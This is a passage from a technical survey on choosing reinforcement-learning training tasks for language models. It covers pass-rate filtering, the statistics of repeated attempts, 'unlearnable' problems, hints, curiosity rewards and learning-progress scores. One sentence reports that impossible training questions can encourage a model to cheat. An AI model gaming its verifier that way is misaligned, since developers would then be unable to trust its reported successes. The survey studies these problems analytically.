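| 0.5, then 0.1 | 18.3% | 33.7% | 11 |
| 0.3 only | 15.7% | 32.4% | 11 |
| 0.1 only | 17.1% | 33.4% | 2 |
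| No training | 13.6% | 29.7% | 0 |

A target pass rate of 0.1 gave slightly better test scores than a target of 0.3 but led to far fewer solved goalposts. Harder tasks may improve general performance while moderately hard ones act as stepping stones, so the best target may depend on what the developer wants.

Each of the three runs at 0.3 solved at least four goalposts, and no run at 0.1 solved more than one. The evidence from test scores is weaker. For problems solved in one attempt, the gap between these two targets is no larger than the variation between runs. For problems solved within 20 attempts, the gap is much larger, but the researchers chose the best checkpoint of each run by this same score on the same test problems. The experiment didn't test 0.5 alone, so it doesn't show whether the usual peak is better or worse than the alternatives.

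### How many generated tasks fall within a band

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) measures how pass rates are distributed among generated tasks. The tasks are planning problems, such as choosing how many of each product to make within a budget. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter language model, writes a story, a mathematical model of the problem and code to solve it. An established optimisation program solves the mathematical model to produce the answer key. The solver is the same language model, but it is given only the story.

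Over 15 rounds of training, the researchers gave the current solver eight attempts at every problem whose mathematical model had passed this check. It failed all eight on 55.7% of the problems, succeeded one to six times on 32.3%, and succeeded seven or eight times on 12.0%. A developer who kept every problem with a mixed outcome would therefore retain between about 32% and 44% of them.

The check confirms that the mathematical model has a solution, but not that the story describes that model. The generator is prompted to make the two match, but no step compares them directly. Some of the 55.7% are presumably stories with a missing or altered fact, like Task D, and others are sound problems beyond the solver's ability. The published figures can't show how many are of each kind.

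Jiang and colleagues discard problems with zero or eight successes. They draw half of the training problems from those with one or two successes, 30% from those with three to six, and 20% from those with seven. This mixture worked better than versions that favoured medium or easy problems. Favouring easy problems hurt performance most on the harder benchmarks, which agrees with what Pikus and colleagues found, that models learn the most from hard problems.

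The system also relabels old problems as training continues, because a hard problem may become easy as the solver improves.

### The error in eight attempts

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of p. A task with a true pass rate of 0.05 has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight, and a developer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A single success in eight is also weak evidence, because the standard 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.3% to 53%. That range covers both the coin flip and tasks that the solver almost never passes.

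The next table shows how often a task with a given true pass rate would fall into four of the bands.

| True pass rate | 1–3 of 8 | 1–7 of 8 | 3–7 of 10 | 1–5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 8% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 34% | 1% | 40% |
| 0.125 (Task A) | 65% | 66% | 12% | 74% |
| 0.5 (Task B) | 36% | 99% | 89% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.04% | 57% | 7% | 0.2% |

The band of one to three successes in eight is the only one here that accepts the algebra problem much more often than the coin flip. It still accepts more than a third of coin flips, and it does not filter out random tasks with a lower pass rate, such as guessing three flips in a row. *GASP*'s band for easier variants, three to seven successes in ten, accepts 89% of coin flips but only 12% of tasks like Task A.

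When nearly impossible tasks are common, many of the tasks in a low pass-rate band may be there by luck. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks with a true pass rate of 0.01 and 100 with a true pass rate of 0.125, and the band covers one to three successes in eight attempts. On average, 77 tasks from the first group and 65 from the second would fall in the band. More than half of the selected tasks would then have true pass rates far below their measured ones, and many of these would get a different label in a second round of attempts.

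The developer can reduce this error by running fresh attempts on the selected tasks, as Rutherford and colleagues did with their worst maps. Halving the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), takes four times as many attempts. Extra attempts are practical in a fast simulator but much less so on slow software tasks. Predicting the pass rate from the solver's internal activations might save some of them.

When the pass rate p is estimated from n attempts, the score p(1 − p) averages (n − 1)/n of its true value, or 7/8 for eight attempts. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects this but doesn't change the ranking of tasks that had the same number of attempts.

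### Skill and luck can have the same pass rate

More attempts do not solve the main problem, which is telling learnable tasks from random ones. Suppose a solver finds the key substitution in an algebra problem half the time and wins a coin flip half the time. If attempts are independent, any sequence of successes and failures is equally likely on both tasks. A million attempts would therefore give very precise estimates of both pass rates but no evidence about which task is worth practising.

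The answers themselves contain more information than the pass rate. A developer can submit the same answer to the verifier several times and split the variance into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average variance when the verifier regrades one answer + variance between the average rewards of different answers

For Task B, the first part is 0.25 and the second is zero, because "heads" and "tails" win equally often. For Task A, the first part is zero and the second is 0.11, because the verifier always accepts the right answer and rejects all others. Regrading needs no new rollouts, so finding verifiers that behave randomly this way takes little compute.

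But regrading does not detect randomness that a generator has already written into the answer key. If the key records one past coin flip as "heads", the verifier gives the same verdict on "heads" every time. All of the variance then comes from differences between answers, as it does for a sound algebra problem. Wrong keys and lucky guesses about missing facts produce the same pattern.

Ambiguous wording can also produce mixed results without any gap in the solver's skill. Jiang and colleagues give an example from an existing benchmark, where the task is to find the cheapest weekly diet from five foods. One food is by far the cheapest source of calories, at $2 for a 114-calorie portion, and the diet needs 1,796 calories. The problem doesn't specify whether portions must be whole. Sixteen portions cost $32, the accepted answer, but a solver that allows fractional portions needs only 15.75 and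 gets $31.51. The second answer differs by 1.5%, more than the 1% tolerance that Jiang and colleagues allow during training. A solver that read the problem each way half the time would have a pass rate of one half and the maximum score of 0.25, and training would teach it which reading matches the answer key.

Training a solver on many similar tasks and then testing it on new ones can distinguish learnable difficulty from randomness when the initial pass rate does not. Practice on a hundred algebra problems can raise the solver's pass rate on problems it has never seen. After practising on a hundred recorded coin flips, it may know all hundred answers, but it will still get only about half of the next hundred right.

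## Tasks the solver never or almost never solves

A developer can test whether practice carries over to new tasks only if the solver sometimes succeeds. If every rollout fails, the developer has to change the number of attempts, the scoring, the help the solver gets, or the solver itself to learn more about the task.

### What zero successes prove

If the true pass rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound:

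upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 128 failures with no success, the upper bound on the pass rate is about 2.3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Getting the bound below one in a million takes about three million attempts, all of them failures. A task with a pass rate of 2.3% would still be useful for training, because about one in six groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

Failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose half the tasks in a collection are impossible and the other half have a pass rate of 1%. Eight failures on a task raise the probability that it is impossible from 50% to only 52%, and 128 failures raise it to 78%. If the hard tasks instead have a pass rate of 0.1%, 128 failures raise it to only 53%. A single success shows that the task is possible, provided that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

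Real collections contain tasks this hard. In Zhu and Han's study, the small model made eight fresh attempts at each of the 147 problems it had never solved. It solved about three of them on average, which is an average pass rate of roughly 0.3%.

### Hard tasks that stay unlearned despite successes

A few successes don't guarantee that the solver will learn. Chen and colleagues called a mathematics problem hard if the solver's initial pass rate was below 10%. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the solver earned at least one reward on it during training but passed fewer than 10% of 32 attempts at the end. They trained each of three models three times, and counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs gave the same result. The table gives shares of the hard problems.

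| Solver | Unlearnable | Learnable | No reward in at least one run | Runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

A shortage of correct attempts does not seem to explain why the solver fails to learn some problems. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling 32 rollouts per problem and training on exactly one correct and seven wrong ones, reusing an old correct rollout when they had no new one. The learnable problems improved more slowly under this scheme, but the unlearnable ones still lagged behind. Training on only the unlearnable problems with groups of 64 rollouts made no real difference, and neither did loosening the limits on how far each update can move the model. When the researchers trained the smallest model directly on correct solutions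 from a 7-billion-parameter model, it improved on the other problems but hardly at all on the unlearnable ones.

Easier practice didn't help much either. For each unlearnable problem, GPT-5 wrote five similar problems and also broke the original into subproblems. The solver learned the subproblems faster than it had ordinary hard problems, but it barely improved at the original problems. Training on all the other problems first and adding the unlearnable ones later also failed.

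Chen and colleagues then compared gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training on a task would change the model's parameters, so practice on one task should help with another that has a similar gradient. The unlearnable problems had gradients unlike those of other problems, even near copies. One is to find the positive integer x that satisfies x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379², and a variant replaces 379 with 991. The same identity solves both, because the left side always equals (x² + 3x + 1)². But the cosine similarity between the gradients of this problem and its variants was only 0.30, where 1 means the same direction. Easy problems typically scored above 0.7.

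Some correct answers were also lucky. One problem asks for the volume of a region in which x, y and z are never negative. The solver described a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, calculated its area as 256, divided by eight for no valid reason, and got the correct answer, 32. Rewarding that attempt teaches the solver nothing useful for other problems. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers and gave much lower marks on the unlearnable problems than on the learnable ones.

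Chen and colleagues conclude that the models represent these problems badly and that reinforcement learning can't easily repair this. Models given a further 20 billion tokens of ordinary training did have more similar gradients on hard problems, but the researchers didn't test whether those problems had become learnable.

### How stable the unlearnable label is

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, researchers at the University of Dhaka repeated the basic experiment with the smallest model and found that it does improve on the 156 problems in the original unlearnable set. In their main run, the average reward on these problems rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 on the learnable problems and 0.380 on the easy ones. In separate tests before and after training, the pass rate rose by 12 to 13 percentage points, enough to put the average problem above the 10% threshold. The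 training rewards imply a rise of only four or five points, so it is clearer that the model improved than by how much.

Which tasks count as never or almost never solved depends heavily on how researchers combine their runs. The Dhaka team took 292 problems that one saved version of the model passed in at most 10% of 128 attempts, and applied different rules for excluding problems without rewards.

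| Rule | Problems labelled unlearnable |
|---|---|
| Leave out a problem if any of five runs gave no reward (the original rule) | 74 |
| Use a single run | 145 to 150 |
| Leave out a problem with no success in 128 test attempts | 181 |
| Leave out a problem only if all five runs gave no reward | 228 |

The main text of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* describes the 181 problems as those with no success in 128 attempts, but the paper's other counts add up only if the 181 are the problems with at least one success.

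The original rule removes more problems as runs are added, because each run is another chance for a very hard problem to yield no reward. Each problem got about 53 attempts per run. A problem with a constant pass rate of 2% would have a 34% chance of yielding no reward in one run, and an 88% chance of yielding none in at least one of five. The rule removed 218 of the 292 problems for lack of reward, and the model later solved 116 of those 218 at least once in 128 attempts.

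Labels also change when the model stays the same. The Dhaka team measured agreement between two sets by dividing the number of problems in both by the number in either. Two rounds of 32 attempts with the same model gave 80% agreement, and separately trained models gave 75%, so most of the apparent difference between training runs came from chance in sampling.

The team then estimated how many attempts per problem would make two rounds agree.

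| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63% |
| 16 | 73% |
| 40 | 80% |
| 242 | 90% |
| 2,111 | 95% |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the 128 attempts used for the estimate. The team recorded its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts in advance, and the measured agreement was about three points higher than predicted in both cases, within the stated margins. The number of attempts needed depends on how many problems lie close to the 10% threshold, so it will differ for other models and collections. With the same total of 128 attempts, pooling them into one round gave 88% agreement, while requiring a problem to qualify in each of four rounds of 32 gave 79%.

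The gradient evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The Dhaka team averaged each problem's gradients over correct attempts, and the median unlearnable problem had only 8, compared with 65 for an easy one. Averages over fewer attempts are noisier, so they look less alike. Gradients were originally 2.3 times as similar among easy problems as among unlearnable ones, but this fell to 1.5 times when the team used 11 correct attempts per problem in both groups. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct attempts for this comparison, and they were among the easier unlearnable problems.

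The finding that the solver improves much more slowly on some hard problems than on others still holds. A shortage of updates doesn't fully explain it, because 35 of the 156 problems contributed to at least as many updates as the average learnable problem, and the solver still improved slowly on them. The Dhaka team did not repeat the experiments in which attempted remedies failed, so its work leaves those results unchallenged. But eight or sixteen attempts are too few to call an individual problem unlearnable. How far these results extend to larger models is unclear, because the team trained only a 0.5-billion-parameter model and allowed it 1,024 tokens per response, compared with 5,120 in the original experiment.

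### Partial credit and long plateaus

A verifier that gives partial credit can detect progress that a pass-or-fail verifier misses. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the solver could not have seen solutions in training. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain colour sequence. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these in 128 attempts.

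Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Suppose seven programs in a group pass two of ten tests and one passes six. The GRPO formula gives the better program an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone complete solution would get, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. Partial scores therefore gave the solver a training signal, but they stopped improving after about 100 steps, and fewer than one attempt in 10,000 was a complete solution.

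The researchers then went back to rewarding only complete solutions, starting from this partly trained model. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps of 768 attempts each, or roughly 346,000 attempts. It then rose abruptly, and the trained model could solve all the test puzzles in the family. A developer who stopped at step 400 would probably have concluded that the puzzles were unlearnable.

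Partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial score rose a little and then levelled off, and the solver never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that the method's success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the puzzles, so a stronger model might have succeeded.

Practice on related puzzles can replace partial credit if the puzzles are similar enough to the target puzzles. Sun and colleagues first trained the solver on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. The solver nearly mastered the target puzzles after training on the family that involved matching colour patterns, but its success rate stayed low after training on the one that involved reading the colours as binary numbers.

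Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of these plateaus in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They analyse a simplified language model that can already perform each step of a calculation and must learn to chain the steps. Beyond a certain number of steps, the initial training signal becomes exponentially weak. If the training set also includes slightly shorter chains, the model learns those first, which makes the next length learnable, and the reward rises steadily. If the lengths jump from short to very long, the reward stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly.

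Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a language model to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths were closely spaced, the model progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. When there were large gaps between lengths, its success on longer numbers stayed near zero for long periods, sometimes until training ended. A solver may therefore fail a sound task because the training set lacks the intermediate tasks that lead up to it. A generator can write some of these intermediate tasks, as in a method called SOAR.

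Partial credit doesn't help with Task C, the hash puzzle. Even a small change to the input of a good hash function flips about half of the output bits, so a guess whose hash matches more bits of the target is no closer to the answer, and rewarding matched bits would add only noise.

### Hints and stronger solvers

A developer can also give the solver hints, as Zhu and Han did with their 147 unsolved problems. The solver succeeded more often when they showed it more of a solution by the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

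| Share of the solution shown | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| One quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

A solver that succeeds with a hint can finish the solution but may not have been able to start it alone. Hints can also make a faulty task look sound. In Task D, the baker's problem, a hint that mentions twelve rolls per tray supplies the missing fact. In the hash puzzle, a hint that includes the input gives away the answer without teaching the solver how to find one. In Task E, a correct hint leads to 18, which is still marked wrong because the answer key is wrong.

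For this reason, the solver has to keep succeeding as the hints get shorter. Zhu and Han set a maximum hint length for each problem. Each time the solver returns to a problem, their method shows it a random number of solution steps up to that maximum. If at least half the attempts succeed, the number shown becomes the new maximum; otherwise the maximum stays the same. Zhu and Han reason that a success is firm evidence that the solver can manage with that much help, but a failure with a short hint is weak evidence while the solver is still improving.

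AdaBack, an existing method, also gives longer hints after failures. By the end of training, the new method showed problems without any hint about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for AdaBack, and scored 1.5 points higher on average across nine benchmarks.

The solver's results on new problems suggest that it did more than memorise the hints. Zhu and Han set aside 22 problems that it had also failed 64 times before training. After training with hints on other problems, it passed 31.8% of its attempts at these 22. After ordinary GRPO it passed 23.9%, which means it could learn to solve many of them without hints. Training the solver to copy the full solutions, without reinforcement learning, raised its average on the nine benchmarks by 3 points, compared with 10.5 for the hint method.

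If a stronger solver succeeds without help, the task has an answer that a model can find and the verifier accepts. A weaker solver may still be unable to learn it. The 7-billion-parameter model in Chen and colleagues' experiment solved problems that the 0.5-billion-parameter model could not learn even from the larger model's solutions. The stronger solver's failures are harder to interpret. Zhu and Han dropped the 11 problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 failed, although the fault could have been in the problem, the answer key or DeepSeek's reasoning.

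### Signs before the first success

Failed attempts may help identify which problems a model is close to solving. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps. For each token in a response, they calculated how many continuations the model was effectively choosing between. They divided the average over the first fifth of the response by the average over the whole response. This ratio tended to be higher in failed attempts at problems that the model solved a few steps later. One interpretation is that the model could still start these problems in several ways but always started the others in much the same way.

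The signal is weak, though. On coding tasks with a different model, a similar ratio averaged 1.10 for tasks the model solved at the next step and 1.07 for those it did not. In a pair with one task of each kind, the solved task would have the higher ratio about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Many of the first successes may also be due to chance. In one part of the experiment, 120 training problems went from no successes to at least one, while 116 went the other way. Problems with a very low pass rate switch back and forth like this even if the model doesn't change. Some of the problems the ratio picks out may therefore be ones the model could already solve occasionally.

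The researchers also used the ratio in training. When every attempt in a group fails, their method penalises attempts with a high ratio more strongly, on the theory that the model can change course more easily in those attempts. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the model trained this way solved 80% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 70% for the model trained with ordinary GRPO. Results with a Llama model were mixed. On the 2025 competition, it solved 13% with their method and 20% with GRPO.

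### Discarding unsolved tasks in practice

Developers of large models usually can't test each task this much. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It treated a task as too hard if all or most of the rewards in a group were zero. The report defines difficulty as difficulty "for training a particular model", so Reflection discarded these tasks because it judged that the model couldn't use them, and they may still have solutions.

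Reflection also looked for tasks that seemed too hard for the wrong reasons, such as missing context, formatting errors, a required website that the model couldn't reach, or time and memory limits that were too strict. Impossible questions were another concern because they can encourage a model to cheat.

More thorough testing would have taken a lot of compute. At the 242 attempts per task that the Dhaka team projected for 90% agreement, three million tasks would take 726 million rollouts. Beam's whole four-week reinforcement learning run used a little over 100 million.

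Developers can save unsolved tasks and try them again with a stronger model. OpenAI's work in October 2026 shows how many difficult problems a new model can make progress on. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error, so even an apparent success needs a reliable check.

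The model made no reported progress on the other 3,600 or so problems, but this is weak evidence that it couldn't solve them. If one prompt counts as one attempt, a single failure is compatible with a pass rate as high as 95%.

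## Learning progress as a measure of what can be learned

Learning progress is the change in the solver's pass rate, or in its error, during training. It should distinguish tasks that have the same pass rate but differ in whether practice improves it, such as solving an algebra problem and predicting a coin flip. Researchers first used this measure to guide robots and game-playing agents, which also encountered randomness they couldn't learn to predict.

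### The noisy TV

Some games give a reward only after a long series of correct moves, so an agent that moves at random almost never earns one. Researchers therefore add a reward for exploring. In the simplest version, a model predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the model's error. New places are hard to predict, so the agent goes there. The model then improves, the reward falls, and the agent moves on. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al.) reports surprisingly good results from this reward alone across 54 standard environments, but also shows its limits where events are random.

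No model can predict the next frame of television static, so the prediction error stays high, and so does any reward based on it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* demonstrates this noisy-TV problem in a maze, where an agent that finds a television playing random channels can get stuck watching it.

The trap also occurs in games that were not designed to contain it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports one in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which a getaway car drives between banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept driving in and out, and explored less and less of the maze. Its game score rose anyway, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car.

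### Rewarding the improvement

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described the trap and proposed rewarding the fall in error. One network predicts the environment, and a second predicts how large the first one's error will be in each situation. Both networks train after every observation, and the agent's reward is the drop in expected error. The agent earns nothing for observing static, where the expected error stays high, or a familiar corridor, where it is already low.

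In a test world with 100 states, some reactions were random and others predictable. The network's error on the predictable ones fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. Schmidhuber later compared the principle to the behaviour of babies and scientists, who lose interest in what they can predict and in what stays unpredictable despite some effort.

In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, Oudeyer and Kaplan gave a robot a similar drive. The robot first spent time in situations that were easy to learn, then moved to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. This progression resembles a curriculum, but nobody had to rank the situations beforehand. The later *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) connects the method to research on how children explore.

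### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, adapted the idea to agents that see images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Its error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the prediction and what the agent then sees.
2. A queue of fixed length stores recent observations and actions together with these errors.
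3. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the observations collected so far. An error model trains on the queue, which holds errors made before this update. It therefore learns what error the old dynamics model would make in a given situation.
4. At each new step, the agent earns

reward = error expected from the old dynamics model − actual error of the new one

Because the errors are logarithms, halving the squared error gives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, whether it falls from 0.08 to 0.04 or from 0.008 to 0.004. On static, the old and new errors are equal on average, so the average reward is zero.

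Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, which measures how far new data shift the probability distribution over the model's parameters. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and the same size everywhere, and that the data affect the parameters only through the overall squared error. It also replaces that error with its logarithm.

Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their inequality guarantees only that a large gain comes with a large reward, so a large reward can still accompany a small gain. The theorem also averages over possible parameters, whereas the method in practice averages over one model's recent errors. The assumption of equal noise fails even in a maze with a television in one room. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

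One experiment used a maze with 2,176 possible positions. Without noise, an agent rewarded for unfamiliar views visited 1,276 of them, slightly more than an agent using Learning Progress Monitoring. The Learning Progress Monitoring agent visited the most positions in two noisy versions of the maze, reaching 1,434 with a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when one action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

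The trade-off was clearer in a driving task called Mountain Car. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5% of the possible states, less than four other methods. With noise, it covered the most, 67.0% compared with 61.0% for the next best method, but its results varied widely across five runs. In three Atari games, each tested with and without added noise, it scored highest in four of the six comparisons.

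### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues had taken a different approach, which keeps the reward for error but subtracts the part due to noise. Their network predicts both the next observation and the variance around that prediction:

reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

The constant η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract from the squared error, and was 1 or 2 in the experiments. For a coin flip that counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. A well-trained network also predicts a variance of 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero.

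They tested the method in Space Invaders and Super Mario, with an extra action that filled the screen with random photographs. Their agent did much better than three others that used different exploration rewards. Without the extra action, two of those three did better.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the noise, and that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which an explorer needs to judge. The network also fits its predicted variance to its current errors, so it can treat a hard but learnable pattern it has not yet learned as noise and cancel the reward for studying it.

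Measuring learning progress doesn't require an estimate of the size of the noise. In a test with handwritten digits, some images always led to the same next image and others led to a random one. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both kinds reached zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, they took about 400 steps to reach zero, and the random images received higher rewards until then.

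Progress is harder to measure in language models. Each maze image contained 57,600 numbers, so independent pixel noise mostly averaged out within one frame. A language model's rollout usually produces a single pass or fail, so a developer needs many rollouts to see whether the pass rate has changed.

### Progress in a trial run

To measure progress, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,048 mathematics problems, going through the whole set 20 times, and sorted the problems by how their pass rates changed.

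| Pass rate during training | Problems | Counted as learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Rose steadily by more than 40 points | 200 | yes |
| Rose by less, or less steadily | 394 | yes |
| Changed little (−5 to +15 points) | 253 | yes |
| Above 90% from the start | 659 | no |
| Still below 10% at the end | 527 | no |
| Fell by more than 5 points | 15 | no |

The learnable problems made up 41% of the set. A model trained only on these matched the final accuracy of training on the full set, about 41% on six benchmarks, in 3.6 times fewer steps. But the researchers needed all 20 passes to find these problems, so the result shows how much a very good selector could save rather than the actual savings from one that uses little compute.

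The label also includes problems on which the model made almost no progress. A fair coin flip would typically fall in the third row and count as learnable. Apart from the 15 problems whose pass rate fell, the learnable group is what remains after removing problems the model had mastered at the start and those it still failed at the end.

To test whether the labels were stable, Zhou and colleagues trained the model separately on two sets of 512 problems that had 256 in common. They compared the labels of the shared problems using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 when problems were labeled only as learnable or not learnable, and 0.78 when they were sorted into the six groups. Mastered and unsolved problems make up more than half of the full set and are probably the easiest to label consistently, so these figures are weaker evidence that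 labels are stable for the problems in between.

Their practical method, TRAJVAL, replaces full training with a trial run on 512 problems. The original model and the trial-trained model then both attempt every problem in the full collection of 17,398, which gives an early and a late pass rate for each:

score = (1 − early) × max(0, late − early)

The first factor favours problems with room to improve, and the second is zero for any problem that did not improve. A rise from one in eight to five in eight scores 0.44, and a rise from 90% to 100% scores 0.01. The main run samples each problem in proportion to its score raised to the power 0.3, with a minimum weight of 0.05 so that every problem can still be sampled.

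A controlled comparison gives the best evidence that learning progress provides information beyond the pass rate. Zhou and colleagues took mathematics problems that the model initially solved in about 0.15% of attempts and split them in half by how much the model improved on them in the trial. Training on the half with more improvement gave a best benchmark accuracy of 43.4%, against 33.8% for the other half. The gap was smaller when averaged over all of training, at 35.5% to 33.8%. Problems with higher starting pass rates showed the same pattern.

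In the main experiment, TRAJVAL raised the small model's best mathematics accuracy from 39.7% to 41.1%. Most of that gain may come from the first factor, room to improve, since sampling by it alone reached 40.8% and equalled the full method on logic puzzles. Adding progress to the score made a clearer difference to training speed in mathematics. With the full score, the model matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 66% of the steps, compared with 86% for room to improve alone. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

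The trial takes nearly 60% as much training as the main mathematics run, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as needing little compute because it uses 3% of the problems. It goes through those 512 problems 20 times, for 10,240 visits, while the main run visits each of the 17,398 problems once. The two rounds of attempts at every problem take additional compute. For a single run of this length, the trial uses more compute than it saves.

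With scores from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a 4-billion-parameter model matched its ordinary best accuracy in 66% of the usual number of steps. A developer could therefore run the trial on a small model and reuse the scores for several larger ones.

### Rewarding a generator for the solver's gains

Progress can also guide how tasks are written. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) present SOAR, which rewards a generator when its questions help a solver with other problems. The generator and solver both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers collected competition problems that this model had failed 128 times out of 128 and set half aside for the final test.

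At each step, the generator writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. Four copies of the solver train briefly on each set, and each copy then attempts 64 of the hard problems. The set's reward is the copies' average success rate minus the solver's success rate before training. The generator receives only this reward and has no access to the hard problems.

When the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, an improved copy replaces the starting solver, and the researchers keep the question set that produced it. By the end of a run, they have kept between 128 and 256 questions.

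They then trained new solvers on the kept questions together with the hard training problems. As a control, they trained another generator whose reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate on its questions, or 0 if the solver never succeeded. The table shows how many of the reserved hard problems each solver solved at least once in 32 attempts. MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench are collections of competition problems.

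| Questions added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| From the generator rewarded by pass rate | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| From SOAR | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6–12.0% |
| 6,750 human-written problems | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

SOAR's questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which none of its generators trained on. The absolute improvements are modest, though. On MATH, the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt rose from 0.5% to 1.7%.

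The advantage over the pass-rate reward is less certain than it looks from the averages, because results varied widely between runs. One of the three generators trained on pass rate produced questions that barely helped, while at least one of the others did well. Questions from the untrained generator also worked in some runs. Training the generator on solver progress mainly made good results more reliable.

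SOAR needs a lot of computation because each step trains 16 copies of the solver, so 200 steps require 3,200 short training runs. One SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, which is 16 to 20 times the GPU time of training one new solver for the final comparison. To test whether extra computation alone would help, the researchers gave the solver four times as many rollouts on the hard MATH problems. That raised the result from 9.6% to only 12.4%, but the test used far less computation than SOAR.

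Many of the useful questions had wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 63% of the kept questions well-posed, but judged the listed answers correct for only about a third. One question asked for "the value of x" in the definition of a function, where x has no particular value, and its listed answer was 2. The generator rewarded by pass rate produced more correct answers, about 55%, but its questions were much less varied.

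Sundaram and colleagues conclude that coherent and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a solver that is stuck. The comparison can't show that wrong answers are harmless, because the two generators differed in variety as well as correctness. Correcting the answers while keeping the questions the same would be a better test. Each set also receives a single reward, so a bad question gets the same reward as the 63 others in its set.

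### How much apparent progress is luck

Suppose a developer has a model attempt Task B, the coin flip, eight times before a trial run and eight times after it. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of √(0.25/8), or about 0.18, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.25. The measured pass rate will rise 40% of the time, fall 40% of the time, and stay the same 20% of the time.

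Those changes average to zero, but TRAJVAL's formula sets the losses to zero and keeps the gains, so the average apparent gain is about 0.10 despite no real change. More attempts reduce this apparent gain slowly.

| Attempts at each end | Standard error of the change | Average gain after removing losses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

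The other factor in the score, room to improve, adds to the error. If early attempts at the coin task go badly by chance, the task appears to have both more room to improve and a larger gain. This raises its average score to 0.065, a third higher than if the two factors were calculated from separate attempts.

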